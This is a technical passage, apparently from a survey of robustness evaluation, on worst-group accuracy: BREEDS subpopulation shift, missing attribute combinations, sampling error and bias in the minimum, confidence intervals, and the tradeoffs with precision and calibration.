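| | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Relative accuracy | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer |
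|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 47.5% | 76.6% |

The drop in accuracy ranges from 29 percentage points on Entity-13 to 46 on Non-living-26. Networks with higher source accuracy also tended to lose a smaller share of it, so ordinary progress in image recognition helped with new subclasses too.

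For the last column, Santurkar and colleagues froze all but the network's final layer and refitted that layer on labelled pictures of the target subclasses. This recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy. The features learned from bloodhounds and Pekinese evidently carry much of the information needed to recognise a papillon, but the original final layer was not using it. Networks trained from the start on target pictures did better still. The recovered figures are also slightly inflated, because they picked the best of 13 learning rates by accuracy on the test pictures. Refitting also requires labelled pictures of the target subclasses, which are then no longer unseen, so the experiment shows where the failure occurs but not how to fix it.

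The BREEDS paper also tested training methods designed to make networks less sensitive to small changes in an image. Adversarial training uses pictures that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause errors, and erase noise blanks out a random block of each picture. According to the published accuracies, the largest gain in relative accuracy was 1.9 points for adversarial training (ResNet-50 on Entity-13) and 1.4 points for erase noise (ResNet-34 on Living-17). In other cases these methods did slightly worse than standard training. Adding Gaussian noise to the pictures, or training on versions redrawn in the style of paintings, lowered a ResNet-18's target accuracy by between 7 and 14 points.

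A weakness of relative accuracy is that it rises when source accuracy falls. On Entity-30, a ResNet-50 with the stronger form of adversarial training had a higher relative accuracy than one with standard training (58.9% against 57.3%), but only because it did worse on the source. It classified slightly fewer target images correctly (51.0% against 51.2%).

### The worst group when nobody has named the attribute

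Every target accuracy above is an average over new subclasses, so it can be high even if the model fails on one of them. Living-17 has 34 test subclasses of equal size, so misclassifying every image in one lowers the average by at most 2.9 points. In Entity-13, which has 130 test subclasses, the drop is at most 0.8 points.

Later comparisons report worst-group accuracy for Living-17, but its groups differ from those in Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, any bird could appear against any background, whereas a breed is tied to its class. Cats and dogs share no breeds, and a papillon differs from a bloodhound in the features that a model needs to recognise a dog. Yang and colleagues, who included Living-17 in their comparison of training methods, acknowledge that it is difficult to define an attribute for this data set. They treat each of the 17 superclasses as one group, so worst-group accuracy becomes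 worst-class accuracy.

That figure is still an average over the two test subclasses of the weakest superclass. Standard training scored 27.7% in their experiments, which could mean about 28% on both subclasses or 55% on one and zero on the other. ImageNet's labels would allow accuracy to be measured on each of the 34 subclasses separately. The lowest subclass accuracy could not be higher than the worst-class figure. It would also be noisier, because the 1,700 test pictures work out to 50 per subclass, so each picture would count for two percentage points.

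The lack of an attribute also limits what training methods can do. Methods that give more weight to small classes have no imbalance to correct, since all 17 superclasses are the same size. Three such methods in the comparison scored 27.7% on Living-17, the same as standard training. A few others scored several points higher, with the best reaching 33.1%, but Yang and colleagues found no overall progress across the three data sets that test unseen groups.

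### Subclasses that a pretrained network has already seen

Most image classifiers today start from a network pretrained on a large dataset, usually ImageNet for ResNet-50. This defeats the purpose of BREEDS, which is to test classifiers on subpopulations absent from training. A network pretrained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes has already been trained on about 1,300 pictures labelled "papillon" and as many labelled "Great Pyrenees", so those breeds are not new to it even if later training leaves them out.

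Yang and colleagues avoided the problem. They used pretrained weights for every other image data set and trained from scratch on Living-17. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, state that they used a pretrained ResNet-50 for image data and name no exception. Their scores suggest that there was none:

| Living-17 | Starting point | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
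|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues, standard training | source subclasses only | 58.2% | |
| Yang and colleagues, standard training | from scratch | | 27.7% |
| To and colleagues, standard training | apparently pretrained | | 48.0% |
| To and colleagues, longer standard training | apparently pretrained | | 53.3% |
| To and colleagues, prototype ensemble | apparently pretrained | 87.0% | 63.0% |

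For standard training, To and colleagues report the same worst-group scores as Yang and colleagues on eight of their shared data sets, but their scores on the ninth, Living-17, differ by 20 points. To and colleagues' average accuracy of 87.0% on Living-17 is also about 29 points above what a ResNet-50 reached in 2020 after training on the source alone, and slightly above what it reached after its last layer was refitted on the target subclasses. Better training could account for some of this, but the simpler explanation is that the network had already been trained on the target subclasses, which would produce similar numbers.

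The prototype ensemble replaces the network's final layer. For each class, it learns 15 reference points, called prototypes, in the network's feature space, and it classifies a picture by its distance from them. A penalty keeps the prototypes of one class from resembling each other, so that different prototypes can represent different kinds of dog. The gain from 53.3% to 63.0% is a valid comparison of two classifiers using the same features. But if those features come from ImageNet, the comparison measures how well each classifier groups familiar breeds under one label, which is an easier problem than the one BREEDS was designed to test.

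The size of the gain depends on a setting that controls how sharply the classifier responds to distance. When To and colleagues tried four values, worst-class accuracy on Living-17 ranged from 55.3% to 63.0%, while average accuracy stayed between 86.9% and 87.2%. The headline figure of 63.0% comes from the best of these values. With the worst, the advantage over longer standard training shrinks to two points.

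BREEDS scores from different papers are comparable only if the networks started from the same weights. Pretraining on a different dataset would not necessarily keep the test subpopulations out of training, because any large set of web photographs is likely to include held-out dog breeds such as papillons, and few such sets come with a list of their contents.

### Missing combinations of class and attribute

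In a milder kind of absence, which is more common in practice, the training data contains every class and every attribute value but lacks some pairs of the two. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) examined 12 image collections and found many combinations of attributes with only a few examples, a less extreme case than having none. Accuracy fell steadily as combinations became rarer.

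One can turn Waterbirds into such a test by removing the birds on mismatched backgrounds from the training set. The background then predicts the class perfectly, so classifying by background fits the training data as well as classifying by bird. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports scores for a version called Waterbirds-100%, whose name implies this design, and for the usual version, in which 95% of birds are on matching backgrounds. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was 64.9% on the usual version and 46.4% on Waterbirds-100%, and average accuracy fell from 90.7% to 74.8%. Including the other 5% of birds, about 240 pictures, evidently improves accuracy a great deal. Worst-group accuracy does not fall to zero without them, presumably because some features of birds are easier for a network to learn than some features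 of forests and lakes.

*Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) cites results for a version of CelebA with one combination of attributes missing from training, apparently blond women. Standard training classified 87.0% of the test pictures correctly, but only 4.0% of those in the worst group. Group DRO, which trains for the worst group rather than the average, raised worst-group accuracy to 71.7%. It had no examples of the missing group to train on, so the gain must come from balancing the groups that were present.

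The paper's own method fills the gap with generated images. It trains an image generator to treat hair colour and gender as independent, uses it to produce 20,000 faces spread evenly over all combinations, and trains a classifier on those alone. The paper reports a worst-group accuracy 9% above the earlier methods and a slightly lower overall accuracy. The comparison is only approximate, because the figures for the earlier methods come from another paper. The method also assumes that the generator can correctly draw a combination it has never seen, which is plausible for hair colour but less so where two attributes affect each other's appearance.

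Yang and colleagues adapted two existing benchmarks to test unseen groups. The first, ImageNetBG, uses a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2020 to measure how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. The model trains on 183,006 ordinary pictures. For the 4,050 test pictures, Xiao and colleagues cut out objects and placed them on the backgrounds of other, randomly chosen pictures. The backgrounds aren't labelled, so the worst group is again the worst class. Standard training reached 76.8% accuracy on that class, a much smaller failure than on Living-17, where the objects themselves are new.

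The second is NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 classes in six settings: autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water. This gives 360 pairs of class and setting. Yang and colleagues used pairs with fewer than 75 pictures only for validation and testing. They set aside 25 pictures from each remaining pair for validation and 50 for testing, and trained on the rest. A class might therefore appear in five settings during training and in the sixth only at test time.

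Standard training got 35.0% on the worst pair. When the validation data had labelled settings, it averaged 84.5% and got 37.6% on the worst pair. These low figures are partly due to the number of groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) treats group accuracies as independent draws from one distribution and points out that the lowest can then only fall as groups are added. With 360 groups, one very hard or very unlucky group is almost certain. The paper suggests looking at the few worst groups together, such as the worst three.

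The small pairs make this worse. Several methods score exactly 33.3% on NICO++ in every run. In a group of 50 pictures, each picture counts for two percentage points, so a score of 33.3% is impossible, and the worst group must be one of the pairs that had too few pictures. To and colleagues report an improvement on NICO++ from 33.3% to 50.0%, which in a group of six pictures would mean getting three right instead of two.

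Another difficulty with that result is that the ensemble had seen examples of the missing combinations, with their class labels, before the test. To and colleagues train it on the validation set, as do other methods that refit the last layer, and in NICO++ that set contains pictures of the combinations that Yang and colleagues removed from training. On ImageNetBG, most of the apparent progress came from longer training with more varied versions of the pictures, which raised the worst-class accuracy of standard training from 76.8% to 86.4%. The ensemble added another 1.7 points.

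## How worst-group accuracy is defined and estimated

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of a model's accuracies on a stated list of groups. If the groups have accuracies a₁, …, aₖ, then

worst-group accuracy = min(a₁, …, aₖ).

*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) defines each group's accuracy over the group's whole distribution, so it is the probability of correctly classifying a new example from that group. A test set gives only an estimate of that probability. For a small group, the estimate can easily be several percentage points off, and taking the lowest of several estimates adds further error.

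### The worst group is also the worst mixture

As before, let β₁, …, βₖ be the groups' shares in the target data, which add up to 1. Call the lowest group accuracy m. Since every group's accuracy is at least m,

β₁a₁ + … + βₖaₖ ≥ β₁m + … + βₖm = m.

The lowest average that any mixture can produce is therefore m, which occurs when the data consist entirely of the worst group.

The result can also be shown geometrically. With three groups, the possible mixtures form a triangle in which each corner represents a single group. Average accuracy is linear in the group shares, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. From any point inside the triangle, one can move in a direction in which the average does not rise until reaching an edge, then follow that edge to a corner in the same way. The lowest average therefore occurs at a corner. The same reasoning applies to k groups, where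 the mixtures form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle.

Sagawa and colleagues apply this result to the loss, so the highest expected loss over all mixtures equals the highest loss of any single group. Group DRO can therefore compare k group losses instead of searching through infinitely many mixtures. The group with the highest loss is not always the one with the lowest accuracy, because a few very confident mistakes can produce a large loss. The proof requires a measure that averages over examples, such as accuracy or loss, so it does not apply to precision.

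A mixture made up of a single group is an extreme case. Anyone who can put a limit on the groups' shares can calculate a less pessimistic minimum for average accuracy. In the hospital example, Model A was right on only 40% of portable scans, but its average accuracy would be at least 85.6% if portable scans made up no more than a fifth of the total. The relevant figure for patients scanned on the portable machine is still 40%.

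### How the choice of groups determines the number

Merging two groups can raise worst-group accuracy but cannot lower it, because the merged group's accuracy is a weighted average of the two original accuracies. Splitting a group can lower worst-group accuracy but cannot raise it, because at least one of the parts has an accuracy no higher than the original group's.

Suppose a model scores 99% on landbirds on land, 88% on landbirds on water, 72% on waterbirds on land and 95% on waterbirds on water. The test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, as in Waterbirds. The same predictions then give very different worst-group accuracies:

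| Grouping | Group accuracies | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| By background | 93.0%, 89.6% | 89.6% |
| By class | 93.5%, 83.5% | 83.5% |
| By class and background | 99%, 88%, 72%, 95% | 72% |
| The same, with waterbirds on land split into two equal halves | 99%, 88%, 84%, 60%, 95% | 60% |

Merging groups also makes the result depend again on the group proportions in the test set. If the test set had the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, where few waterbirds are on land, accuracy on waterbirds as a class would be 93.8% instead of 83.5%, even though accuracy on each of the four groups would not change.

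The last row shows why the guarantee fails when a group's make-up changes, which reweights unlisted subgroups within it. If all future waterbirds on land resembled the half that the model classifies less accurately, accuracy on that group would drop from 72% to 60%, even if the shares of the four listed groups stayed the same.

Real evaluations show the same dependence, as the audit of gender classifiers did when it split faces by both skin type and gender. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coverage, the share of cases in which a model's range of predicted answers contains the true one. The lowest coverage was 87.5% across twelve groups formed from race and education, 88.0% across four racial groups and 89.1% across three levels of education. The figure for twelve groups is doubtful because the paper reports a gap of 13.5 points between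 them, but its highest and lowest coverage are only five points apart.

If every example were its own group, a single mistake would reduce a model's worst-group accuracy to zero. A useful list of groups therefore needs a minimum group size. For their warfarin data, Li and colleagues suggest a minimum share of 5%, which is the share of the least common racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

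Even with a sensible list of groups, one group may score low because it has a larger share of cases that are hard in any group. To check for this, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reweights the whole population to match the group's mix of inputs or labels, then compares accuracy-type measures between the reweighted population and the group. A gap that disappears after reweighting comes from the mix of cases, though the model is still less accurate for the people in that group.

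### Sampling error in small groups

*SAGE* (2026) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) give identical counts for the standard test sets. Waterbirds has 642 pictures of waterbirds on land. CelebA has 9,767 pictures of non-blond women, 7,535 of non-blond men, 2,480 of blond women and only 180 of blond men. The validation sets have only 133 pictures of waterbirds on land and 182 of blond men, so choosing settings by the scores on these groups is noisy too.

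If a model's true accuracy on a group is a, and the group has n independent test examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a) / n).

If a model's accuracy on a group of n examples is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, and about 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value. With group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.9% on the worst group of CelebA (180 blond men) and 91.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds (642 waterbirds on land). The formula gives standard errors of 2.3 and 1.1 points, which match the ones they report.

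A gap of one or two points on CelebA amounts to two to four photographs. If two methods near 89% had separate test sets of 180 blond men, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 3.3 points, so a six-point gap would not quite be significant at the 5% level.

Researchers test competing methods on the same photographs, which can make a comparison more precise. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with upweighting, which trains on every group equally often. On CelebA, upweighting classified 150 of the 180 blond men correctly (83.3%), and group DRO classified 160 correctly. If the two models disagreed on only ten photographs and group DRO was right on all of them, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 500. If they disagreed on thirty and group DRO was right on twenty, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.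 Both cases produce the same two accuracies. Papers could let readers tell them apart by publishing the number of test examples that only one of the two models got right.

### Test-set error and variation between training runs

Many papers report a different kind of error, the variation between models trained with different random seeds. The seed changes details such as the order of the examples, so each run produces a slightly different model. Yang and colleagues train each method with three seeds and report the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Because every run uses the same test pictures, the standard deviation does not measure how much the score would change with a different sample of blond men.

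For standard training on CelebA, they report a worst-group accuracy of 57.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. With 180 test pictures, the standard error from sampling at that accuracy is 3.7 points. Mahajan and colleagues also use three seeds. On CelebA they report 91.0% for group DRO and 89.0% for their own method, each with a standard error of 0.6 points. The 2-point gap amounts to fewer than four of the 180 pictures, although it looks fairly reliable based on the variation between seeds alone.

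Averaging over more runs removes only part of the error. If a method always classified the same 160 of the 180 photographs correctly, all runs would agree exactly, but the result would still have a test-set standard error of 2.3 points. If each photograph instead had an independent 89% chance of being classified correctly in every run, single runs would vary by about 2.3 points, and averaging three would reduce the error to about 1.4. Real test sets lie between these extremes, with some photographs that nearly every run gets wrong.

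The most misleading error bars are those on NICO++, where two methods in the comparison by Yang and colleagues score 33.3% with a standard deviation of 0.0. If the worst group had six pictures and a method classified two of them correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 10% to 70%.

*SpatialBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on the analysis of biological data, handles repeated runs better. It averages the runs on each task, then computes an interval from the variation between tasks, because an interval based on the runs would be too narrow. Categories with few tasks therefore have wide intervals. One category has 7 tasks and another has 39, so if scores varied equally within both, the smaller category's interval would be nearly three times as wide.

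Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors for one trained model per method, which reflect only the uncertainty from a finite test set. Training again might have produced a better or worse model, so a claim about the training method, rather than about one finished model, must also account for variation between training runs.

### Why the lowest estimate tends to be too low

The lowest measured group accuracy is, on average, below the true worst-group accuracy, even though each group's measured accuracy is correct on average. The lowest measurement can never exceed the measurement for the group that is truly worst, and it is sometimes lower because another group scored worse by chance.

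Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of four groups, and each group has 100 test examples. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is 3 points. The lowest of four independent normal values is on average 1.03 standard errors below their common mean, so the measured worst-group accuracy would average about 86.9%, even though the model is equally good on every group.

The error in estimated worst-group accuracy grows with the number of groups. If a model has a true accuracy of 90% on each of 360 groups, and each group has 50 test examples, the expected lowest measured accuracy is about 76%. The NICO++ test set has roughly this layout.

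The downward bias in measured worst-group accuracy is negligible when one group is much worse than the others, because that group will score lowest in almost any test set. The bias matters most when the groups have similar accuracies, which is the aim of training for the worst group. On CelebA, if a model's true accuracy were 90% on all four groups, its lowest measured group accuracy would average about 88.9%. Worst-group accuracy therefore slightly understates the benefit of methods that equalize accuracy across groups.

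Measures of the gap between groups have the same problem in the opposite direction. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the difference between the best and worst group, and found in simulations that all six exaggerate the true gap. For the variance of the group accuracies, they derive the size of the error exactly:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

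In one simulated case, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%. The true variance between groups is zero, but sampling alone gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. An auditor who compares age groups with a larger number of language groups may therefore wrongly conclude that a model treats languages less equally.

### Intervals for the minimum

The bootstrap is a common way to compute confidence intervals. It repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement and recomputes the result each time. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) uses 1,000 resamples and takes the score of whichever group is worst in each one, so the interval reflects uncertainty about which group is worst. The paper also pools the results of five trained models to include variation between training runs.

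A resampled test set contains the chance errors of the original as well as new ones from the resampling. If four groups each have a true accuracy of 90% and 100 test examples, the lowest group accuracy would average about 85.6% across resamples, further from the truth than the original estimate. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which all groups had the same true accuracy, and none of the 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups contained the true value. Subtracting both sources of noise raised the share of intervals containing the true value to between 93.0% and 99.7% across their four scenarios.

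They then applied the correction to a model that predicts income from 1994 US census data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's true positive rate (the share of high earners it identifies) differed between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals for these differences included zero, so they did not rule out equal rates.

A simpler interval for the minimum starts from an interval for each group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals, which are more reliable than the usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors when a group is small or its accuracy is near 100%. For 160 correct answers out of 180, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 83.5% to 92.7%.

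Suppose four groups of 100 examples score 86%, 89%, 91% and 94%. The lower end of a confidence interval for the minimum can be the lowest of the four lower limits, 77.9%. It needs no correction for the number of groups, because it can be too high only if the limit for the truly worst group is too high. The upper end is the lowest of the four upper limits, and it does need a correction because any of those limits might by chance fall below the true minimum. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by four, which widens each group's interval and gives an upper end of 92.6%. Papers usually report worst-group accuracy to one decimal place, but here the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 77.9% and 92.6%.

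The upper and lower estimates of worst-group accuracy can come from different groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) adds 1.64 standard errors to each group's accuracy and takes the lowest result as an "optimist's" figure. It then subtracts 1.64 standard errors from each group's accuracy and takes the lowest result as a "pessimist's" figure. If a group of 10 people has an accuracy of 70% and a group of 1,000 has 80%, the optimist's figure is 82%, from the large group, and the pessimist's is 46%, from the small one. The data are good evidence that some group's accuracy is below 82%, and they cannot rule out one as low as 46%. With many groups, the multiplier for the optimist's figure would have to be larger than 1.64.

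Corrections widen the margins of error when an audit covers many groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) notes that a single margin for every group must be wide enough for the smallest, which makes it too wide to be useful for the rest. The paper instead scales the errors by group size, so that small groups no longer determine the margin for large ones. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox, uses a similar idea to choose which groups to display. It ranks them by both the size of a disparity and the strength of the evidence for it, so a tiny group with an extreme score does not automatically rank first.

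### Borrowing information from other groups

Survey statisticians have long faced the problem of estimating a result for a district in which few people answered. Their methods combine the district's own data with a prediction based on the other districts. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, apply this approach to AI systems. In its basic form, the estimate for a group is

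γ × (the group's own accuracy) + (1 − γ) × (the prediction), where γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

Here d is the squared standard error of the group's own accuracy, and σ² is the variance of the true accuracies around their predictions. Suppose a group scores 80%, the prediction is 90%, and true accuracies typically differ from their predictions by 5 points. With 20 test examples, γ is 0.24 and the estimate is 87.6%. With 2,000 examples, γ is 0.97 and the estimate is 80.3%.

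Kawano and colleagues tested the method on Microsoft's phi-4 language model, using 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. They knew phi-4's result on every question, so they could draw 10% samples, about 27 questions per type, and compare the estimates with the true accuracies. The typical error was 8.2 points when they used each type's sample accuracy unadjusted. Pulling these accuracies towards a common average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when the method also used the question types' categories and the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly.

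*SureMap* (2024) reviews several earlier methods for combining information across groups, including Bayesian models and regression. It notes that James–Stein estimation, a classical method from the 1960s and 1970s, often does about as well. Waterbirds and CelebA have only four groups each, which gives all these methods less information for estimating how much groups differ.

Pooling can also hide a group whose accuracy really is unusually low, because it reduces the typical error across all groups by pulling unusual results towards the prediction. The lowest pooled estimate therefore tends to be higher than the true worst-group accuracy, whereas the lowest plain accuracy tends to be lower. A Bayesian model can avoid this by repeatedly drawing plausible accuracies for all groups together and taking the minimum in each draw.

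Pooling also cannot correct for a test set that is not a random sample of each group. Kawano and colleagues simulated this problem with people's ratings of chatbot answers, making answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be included as others. The resulting bias did not shrink as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

### Larger test groups

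More test examples reduce the standard error without any modelling assumptions, but halving it takes four times as many examples. At an accuracy of 89%, a standard error of one point takes about 980 examples, and half a point takes about 3,900. CelebA has only 1,749 blond men in its training, validation and test sets combined, so reaching a standard error of one point would mean putting more than half of them in the test set.

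The balanced test set in Waterbirds makes the accuracy estimate for waterbirds on land much more precise. With the training proportions, the test set would have contained about 68 of these images, and the standard error at 91.4% accuracy would have been 3.4 points, three times the actual 1.1. Because the images are collages, one could also paste each of the 1,284 test waterbirds onto both backgrounds, which would double the size of the group and reduce its standard error to about 0.8 points.

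## What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Groups are usually defined by both class and attribute, so accuracy on blond men is the share of blond men that the model labels blond. This is the model's recall for the blond class, measured only among men. When the model wrongly labels a man blond, the error lowers its accuracy on non-blond men instead. That group is usually much larger, so the error barely changes its accuracy.

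### False alarms in a large group

Suppose two models classify 1,000 men, of whom 20 are blond. Precision is the share of the men labelled blond who really are blond.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men labelled blond (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| Other men labelled blond (of 980) | 2 | 60 |
| Accuracy on blond men | 40% | 90% |
| Accuracy on other men | 99.8% | 93.9% |
| Precision | 80% | 23% |
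| Accuracy on all men | 98.6% | 93.8% |

From Model C to Model D, the worst-group score rises from 40% to 90%, while precision falls from 80% to 23%. Model D's 60 false alarms lower the larger group's accuracy by only 6.1 percentage points. An archivist who checks every result by hand might prefer Model D, whose 78 flagged pictures include 18 of the 20 blond men. Model C is better for software that acts on each label without a check.

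If blond men make up a share π of all men, r is the accuracy on blond men and s is the accuracy on other men, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

When π is small, a model can have high worst-group accuracy but low precision. On CelebA's test set, a model with 90% accuracy on both blond and non-blond men would label 162 of the 180 blond men and about 754 of the 7,535 other men as blond, a precision of 17.7%.

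Precision also changes with the mix of groups. If a Waterbirds model were 90% accurate on both landbirds and waterbirds against land backgrounds, its precision for waterbirds on those backgrounds would be 72% in the balanced test set but 13% with the training proportions. A useful precision figure therefore needs test data with the group proportions expected in use.

### Precision and calibration in trained models

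Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and measured how worst-group accuracy relates to other metrics. Worst-group accuracy rose with accuracy on a group-balanced test set and with class-balanced accuracy, which is the mean recall over the classes. But as it rose, calibration got worse and worst-case precision, the lowest precision of any class, fell. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and expected calibration error measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

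The table compares their results for standard training and group DRO on individual data sets, and shows how large these changes can be. The last column is AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

| Standard training → group DRO | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 → 78.6 | 60.7 → 70.9 | 12.9 → 9.1 | 91.0 → 95.5 |
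| CelebA | 62.6 → 89.0 | 76.4 → 61.5 | 3.3 → 8.0 | 98.4 → 98.1 |
| CheXpert | 50.2 → 74.5 | 37.6 → 28.3 | 8.6 → 21.1 | 84.8 → 86.0 |
| MIMICNotes | 18.7 → 72.6 | 63.1 → 25.7 | 2.1 → 22.2 | 85.3 → 85.0 |

For these runs, Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself. Other ways of choosing settings might have reduced precision less.

The task in MIMICNotes is to predict from clinical notes whether a patient will die, and about one in ten did. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 54 points but did not improve AUROC, which does not depend on the classification threshold. The model evidently predicted death much more often without getting better at distinguishing patients who would die from those who would survive. About three in four of the patients it flagged survived. Lowering the standard model's threshold would probably have had much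 the same effect.

The paper's summary table gives 83.1% for standard training on MIMICNotes instead of 18.7%. The 83.1% cannot be worst-group accuracy, because worst-group accuracy can never exceed class-balanced accuracy, which was only 59.9%.

On Waterbirds, precision and calibration improved along with worst-group accuracy. A model that relies less on the background makes fewer mistakes on waterbirds on land and also mislabels fewer landbirds on water as waterbirds. AUROC rose by 4.5 points, so the model got better at separating the classes. Waterbirds shows that the conflict between worst-group accuracy and precision is not universal, although Yang and colleagues describe it as fundamental. The conflict is most likely when a method raises worst-group accuracy mainly by predicting the rare class more often. AUROC is less informative about this on CelebA, because the large groups dominate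 it and could hide a better ranking of blond men.

Worst-group accuracy takes no account of how much harm each kind of error does. In CheXpert, the positive label means that an X-ray shows no illness, and only about a tenth of the X-rays have it. The low precision therefore means that many patients whom the model declared healthy were ill, about 72% with group DRO. The worst group under standard training was almost certainly a group of healthy patients. Group DRO recognised more of them, but the published accuracies imply that it also wrongly cleared about one in five ill patients, compared with about one in ten under standard training. In screening, missing an ill patient is usually the more serious error.

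The poorer calibration probably has a similar cause. A model trained as though both classes were equally common will overestimate the probability of the rare one. Suppose it gives an X-ray a 70% chance of showing no illness, or odds of 7 to 3. If only a tenth of X-rays show none, these odds should be multiplied by 1/9, giving 7 to 27, or a 21% chance. Anyone who knows the real proportions can make this correction and then choose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is.

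### When a group's own make-up changes

The guarantee from worst-group accuracy holds only if each group's make-up stays the same. This is least certain for minority groups, because a few dozen training examples may represent a group poorly. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) tested what happens when the minority group itself changes between training and testing.

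In CelebA, the blond men in the training pictures had no glasses, while those in the test pictures wore them. In Waterbirds, the training pictures of waterbirds on land showed only waterfowl, and the corresponding test pictures showed only seabirds. The third data set, Colored MNIST, consists of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to their class. The minority group's test digits were rotated by 90 degrees.

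They compared their method with four others that use group labels. LISA trains on blends of examples, DFR retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, and PDE starts with a balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the original data and then for the shifted data, averaged over three runs.

| Original → shifted | CelebA | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST |
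|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 → 59.8 | 90.6 → 91.7 | 73.1 → 65.9 |
| LISA | 89.3 → 60.6 | 89.2 → 79.1 | 73.3 → 42.9 |
| DFR | 80.7 → 50.3 | 90.2 → 89.2 | 59.8 → 28.0 |
| PDE | 91.0 → 56.3 | 90.3 → 84.4 | 72.6 → 65.3 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4 → 72.1 | 90.8 → 93.7 | 73.6 → 71.8 |

On CelebA, the four existing methods lost between 29 and 35 points. Average accuracy barely changed. For group DRO, it fell from 92.6% to 92.4%, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data and blond men make up only 0.9%. PDE had the highest score on the original data and the second-lowest on the shifted data, so the original ranking was a poor guide to performance under the shift. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the exact figures are noisy, but losses this large are hard to attribute to noise.

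The CelebA experiment left no blond men in glasses in the training data, so among the remaining men, glasses perfectly predicted not being blond. Some of the loss may therefore come from this new spurious correlation rather than from the change to the minority group. Dividing the groups by glasses as well would have revealed the correlation, because blond men in glasses would have been a group with no training examples.

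Mahajan and colleagues left one group out of the training and validation data, kept it in the test data, and repeated this for each group in turn. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 87.3% to an average of 42.3% on Waterbirds, and from 91.0% to 67.8% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, standard training's worst-group accuracy fell from 68.0% to 7.5%.

Both group DRO and the method from Jo and colleagues scored higher on the shifted Waterbirds than on the original because the original counts three land species as waterbirds. Jo and colleagues corrected these labels when they built the shifted version. With corrected labels and no shift, group DRO reached 94.1% and their method 95.1%, so the change from waterfowl to seabirds lowered the scores by 2.4 and 1.4 points. Correcting the labels raised their method's score on the unshifted data from 90.8% to 95.1%, which suggests that the wrong labels lower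 worst-group scores by about four points.

Jo and colleagues' method lost less than the others on CelebA because it prepares for changes within groups. Reweighting alone could not prepare the network for blond men with glasses, since the training data contain none. The method weights the groups as group DRO does, but it also moves each example a short distance within the network's feature space, in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the result. The distance allowed is ε/√n for a group with n training examples, because small groups are the least reliable. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land can therefore move about eight times as far as landbirds on land.

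To choose ε, they sort each group's training examples by similarity and hold out the fifth at each end for validation. A developer could use the same split to check how fragile a worst-group score is, without collecting new data.

If we know the most a group could change, we can still give a weaker guarantee about accuracy. Suppose the model's accuracy on a group is a, and at most a share d of the group's future examples will be of a new kind. If the rest resemble the old ones, accuracy on the group will be at least (1 − d)a. For example, if accuracy is 90% and at most a tenth of future examples are of a new kind, accuracy will be at least 81%.

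### Gaps, balanced averages and Pareto fairness

Several other measures also summarise group accuracies. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, and *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports the variance of the group accuracies. Other papers use group-balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the group accuracies. The invented models below each have three group accuracies, and the gap here is the difference between the highest and lowest.

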